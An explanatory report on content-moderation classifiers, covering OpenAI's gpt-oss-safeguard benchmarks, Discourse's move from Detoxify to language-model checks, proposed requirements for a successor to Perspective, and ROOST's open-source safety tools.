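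### Replacing training with a written policy

An ordinary classifier never receives its operator's rules. It learns them indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, so changing a rule means relabelling and retraining. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight language models that take the rules as input instead. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a check works like this:

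1. The operator writes a policy, such as a gaming forum's rules on discussing ways to cheat.
2. The operator's software sends the policy and a post to the model.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and then a decision.
4. The operator decides what to do with the post, and edits the policy if the decisions seem wrong.

The models are an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI built for its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by having it label content under a policy and rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts. OpenAI aimed to teach the model to apply policies in general, including ones written later.

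OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models they are based on.

| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
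| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look low because the model receives several policies at once and its answer counts only if it is right on all of them. With five policies and independent mistakes, 86% accuracy on each would give a score of 47%. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, so these figures are useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often a model will be wrong on a single policy.

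The additional training raised this score by 12 to 14 points, but F1 on the two public datasets rose by only 3 to 4. Both datasets were at least two years old when OpenAI ran the tests, so the results measure how well the models apply a policy to older text. OpenAI did not report results on newer slang. Its multilingual test measured answers to exam questions instead of classification, so operators who moderate in Swahili or Bengali would need to run their own classification tests.

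Results also depend on the policy's wording. gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, so *AprielGuard* had to supply one to compare the two models. A low score could mean that the policy was unclear. Operators can read the model's reasoning to look for misunderstandings, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy.

OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may be too slow and compute-intensive to check everything on a large platform. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner to review. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power.

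A two-step system like this can still become stale. If the small classifier passes on 60% of harmful posts in new slang and the reasoning model recognizes 95% of those, the system catches 57%. Improving the policy can't help with the 40% that never reach the second model. OpenAI sets its first-step classifiers to pass on as much as possible, which should reduce this loss but uses more compute in the second step.

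### Why a new policy doesn't teach a model new slang

Suppose a forum bans insults against immigrants, and some users start calling immigrants "lamps". The rule hasn't changed, and making it stricter wouldn't help, because the model has no information about what "lamps" means on this forum. An odd sentence such as "two more lamps moved in next door" might provide enough context to detect the meaning, but "I hate lamps" wouldn't.

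A moderator can add the new meaning to the policy, which takes a minute and may work well. But people have to notice the insult first and then keep the list of terms up to date. The model's weights don't change, so the list has to cover more of the language as the model ages. Retraining also depends on people noticing new insults, but a retrained model may learn to recognize related posts that use none of the listed terms.

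### Discourse replaces Detoxify

Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, made this kind of replacement. It launched AI features that included a module for detecting toxic posts (Discourse, 2023). The module ran Detoxify and flagged posts that scored above a threshold that administrators could change. Discourse later reported that this worked well for forums with zero tolerance, such as those run by brands, but flagged too many posts on more relaxed community forums.

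Raising the threshold would probably not have been enough. Detoxify is sensitive to swearing, so it can give a friendly joke and real abuse similar scores. A threshold high enough to allow the joke would also allow some of the abuse. The relaxed forums needed a different definition of harm. Discourse did not give new slang or the model's age as a reason for the change.

The replacement uses a general language model to check posts against instructions that each forum can adapt. Discourse's *Setting up toxicity detection in your community* explains that administrators can run it on every new or edited post, or limit it to certain categories or user groups.

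Discourse withdrew the old module in stages. It was still running in August 2024, when Murtaza told users about a change in *What's next for Toxicity detection in Discourse AI* (2024). Discourse then hid the settings for turning the module on or off but left it working on forums that already used it, according to *Quelles sont les prochaines étapes de la détection de la toxicité*. It later removed the module completely.

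Business and enterprise customers can use a language model that Discourse hosts, at no extra cost. Other forums may have to pay for a model or run their own, which takes far more computing power than running Detoxify. A user also pointed out in Discourse's *Setting up NSFW detection in your community* that a language model may leave a nude image visible for several seconds before flagging it.

Discourse also planned to offer a hosted guard model like ShieldGemma or Llama Guard. It reported that such models did very well in internal tests on the Jigsaw competition data used to train Detoxify. But those comments were years old and publicly available, so the guard models' developers might have trained on them. Recent posts from the relaxed forums would have been a better test of the problem Discourse wanted to solve.

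General language models go out of date too. In a discussion of the Perspective plugin for Discourse, a forum owner wrote that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community. Someone replied that this version was several generations old and that they should try the current one. Switching models is much easier than retraining Detoxify, but it can change which posts get flagged, so administrators should check the new model's decisions on their own forum.

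### Fixed versions and dated tests

Frequent upgrades are a problem for researchers who want to compare toxicity across years. They need a classifier version that stays the same, and evidence of how well it still works. Hartmann and colleagues list both among ten requirements for a successor to Perspective.

| Requirement | What it means for a toxicity tool |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind every result, and keep a version that others can cite |
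| Validity | State what the tool measures, and under what conditions |
| Contextuality | Consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Base scores on how much people agree, not on the model's confidence |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report its results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from what it evaluates |
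| Transparency | Let outsiders audit the weights, training data and annotation guidelines |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities, and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Audit continuously, and publish both the findings and the changes made |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the project by leaving |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify has published weights but inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind "omni-moderation-latest", the name users request. Guard models fall short because their prompt versions are untracked.

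Tracking prompts mostly requires an operator to make a habit of saving each one with the exact weights, threshold and software versions. Validity is harder to achieve because people must label new examples for each language and type of text. Hartmann and colleagues' position paper does not test a system built to these requirements or estimate what one would cost. They also recognize that considering context conflicts with privacy, because it requires collecting more information about the people who write abuse and the people it targets.

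For the record-keeping, they point to lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI that many researchers use to test language models. Every test in it has a version number, which contributors raise whenever they make a breaking change. They also record the date and a description of the change. Readers can then see whether two scores came from the same version of a test.

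Maintainers could test safety classifiers in a similar way. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall on version 1 of a forum's test set, which contains posts from 2025. A year later, the maintainer adds version 2, with posts from 2026, and runs the same weights on both. If recall is still 90% on version 1 but only 78% on version 2, the software is probably working as before, and the newer posts are harder for the model. If recall has also fallen on version 1, something in the software or settings has changed. Each new version needs fresh labels, though, and testing doesn't make the classifier less stale.

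Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use open-weight models with clear version numbers until a successor exists, and recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible. They also want three academic associations in computing, linguistics and communication to set up a permanent working group, with its own funding, to oversee model versions and archive benchmarks.

### Dynabench and ROOST

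Hartmann and colleagues' main example of a successful handover is Dynabench, the platform behind the adversarial rounds for RoBERTa-dyna. Meta started Dynabench and transferred it in 2022 to MLCommons, the non-profit that maintains the AILuminate benchmark. Jigsaw is closing Perspective without a similar transfer. However, Dynabench is a platform for collecting data and testing models, not a classifier that websites depend on every day. A new owner can keep such a platform open, but people still need to contribute new examples.

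ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that maintains open-source safety software. It launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. ROOST's Camille François put its initial funding at $28 million in *Launching ROOST*, while Bloomberg's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported more than $27 million.

ROOST's founding partners include the companies Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. The others are AI Collaborative, the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Project Liberty Institute and organizations linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. François doesn't say how much each partner contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether ROOST could survive losing its largest funder.

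François's review of ROOST's first year, *ROOST in Review* (2025), describes four kinds of work: opening up existing software, taking over code that companies donate, reviving abandoned projects and building new tools. By late 2026 ROOST had three main projects.

| Project | Origin | Purpose | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Donated by Discord | Applies rules written by a platform's staff to activity on the platform | Version 1.1.0, after its first releases had handled over 50 million events a day |
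| Coop | Acquired from the company Cove | Organizes human review of flagged content and reports child abuse images | Version 1.0, released in June 2026 |
| ROOST Model Community | Launched with gpt-oss-safeguard | Helps people find, compare and use other developers' safety models | Models from OpenAI, Zentropi, Mistral, Roblox, Musubi and the research institute Mila |

The release history comes mainly from the list of posts beside ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* reports that Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, an unnamed company with tens of millions of users estimated that Coop had cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%.

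Osprey can help with new slang because staff can write a rule as soon as they notice a term, without waiting for a retrained classifier. Like a word list, the rule may also catch harmless uses. ROOST's plans for 2026 included a way to test a rule on live activity before it takes effect.

The Model Community includes several policy-prompted classifiers. One of them, Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B, is meant to be fast and cheap enough for busy platforms, according to ROOST. Mistral has its own reason to keep Shieldstral, another model in the community, current. Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built it to screen its own training data and chatbot traffic. However, Mistral could improve its internal copy without publishing the new weights.

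In its project roadmap, ROOST rules out creating new detection capabilities itself. It passes users' feedback to model developers, but the roadmap has no plan for ROOST to retrain their models if the developers stop doing so. The closest item in the roadmap is an early idea for turning Osprey's rules into classifiers that keep learning. As of May 2026, ROOST had received many volunteer contributions but had not yet hired full-time engineers for its development team.

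In November 2026, ROOST also announced independent research into the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material, and it plans to develop evaluation datasets for Coop in 2027. The datasets could become the repeated test that most open classifiers lack, if ROOST keeps adding recent examples.

On 16 November OpenAI released a classifier for previously unseen child sexual abuse images that works with Coop. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), its model card reports weaker results on images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups, and explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in real use. The classifier is free, but organizations must apply to OpenAI for access, so they depend on one company's continued support, as Perspective's users did.
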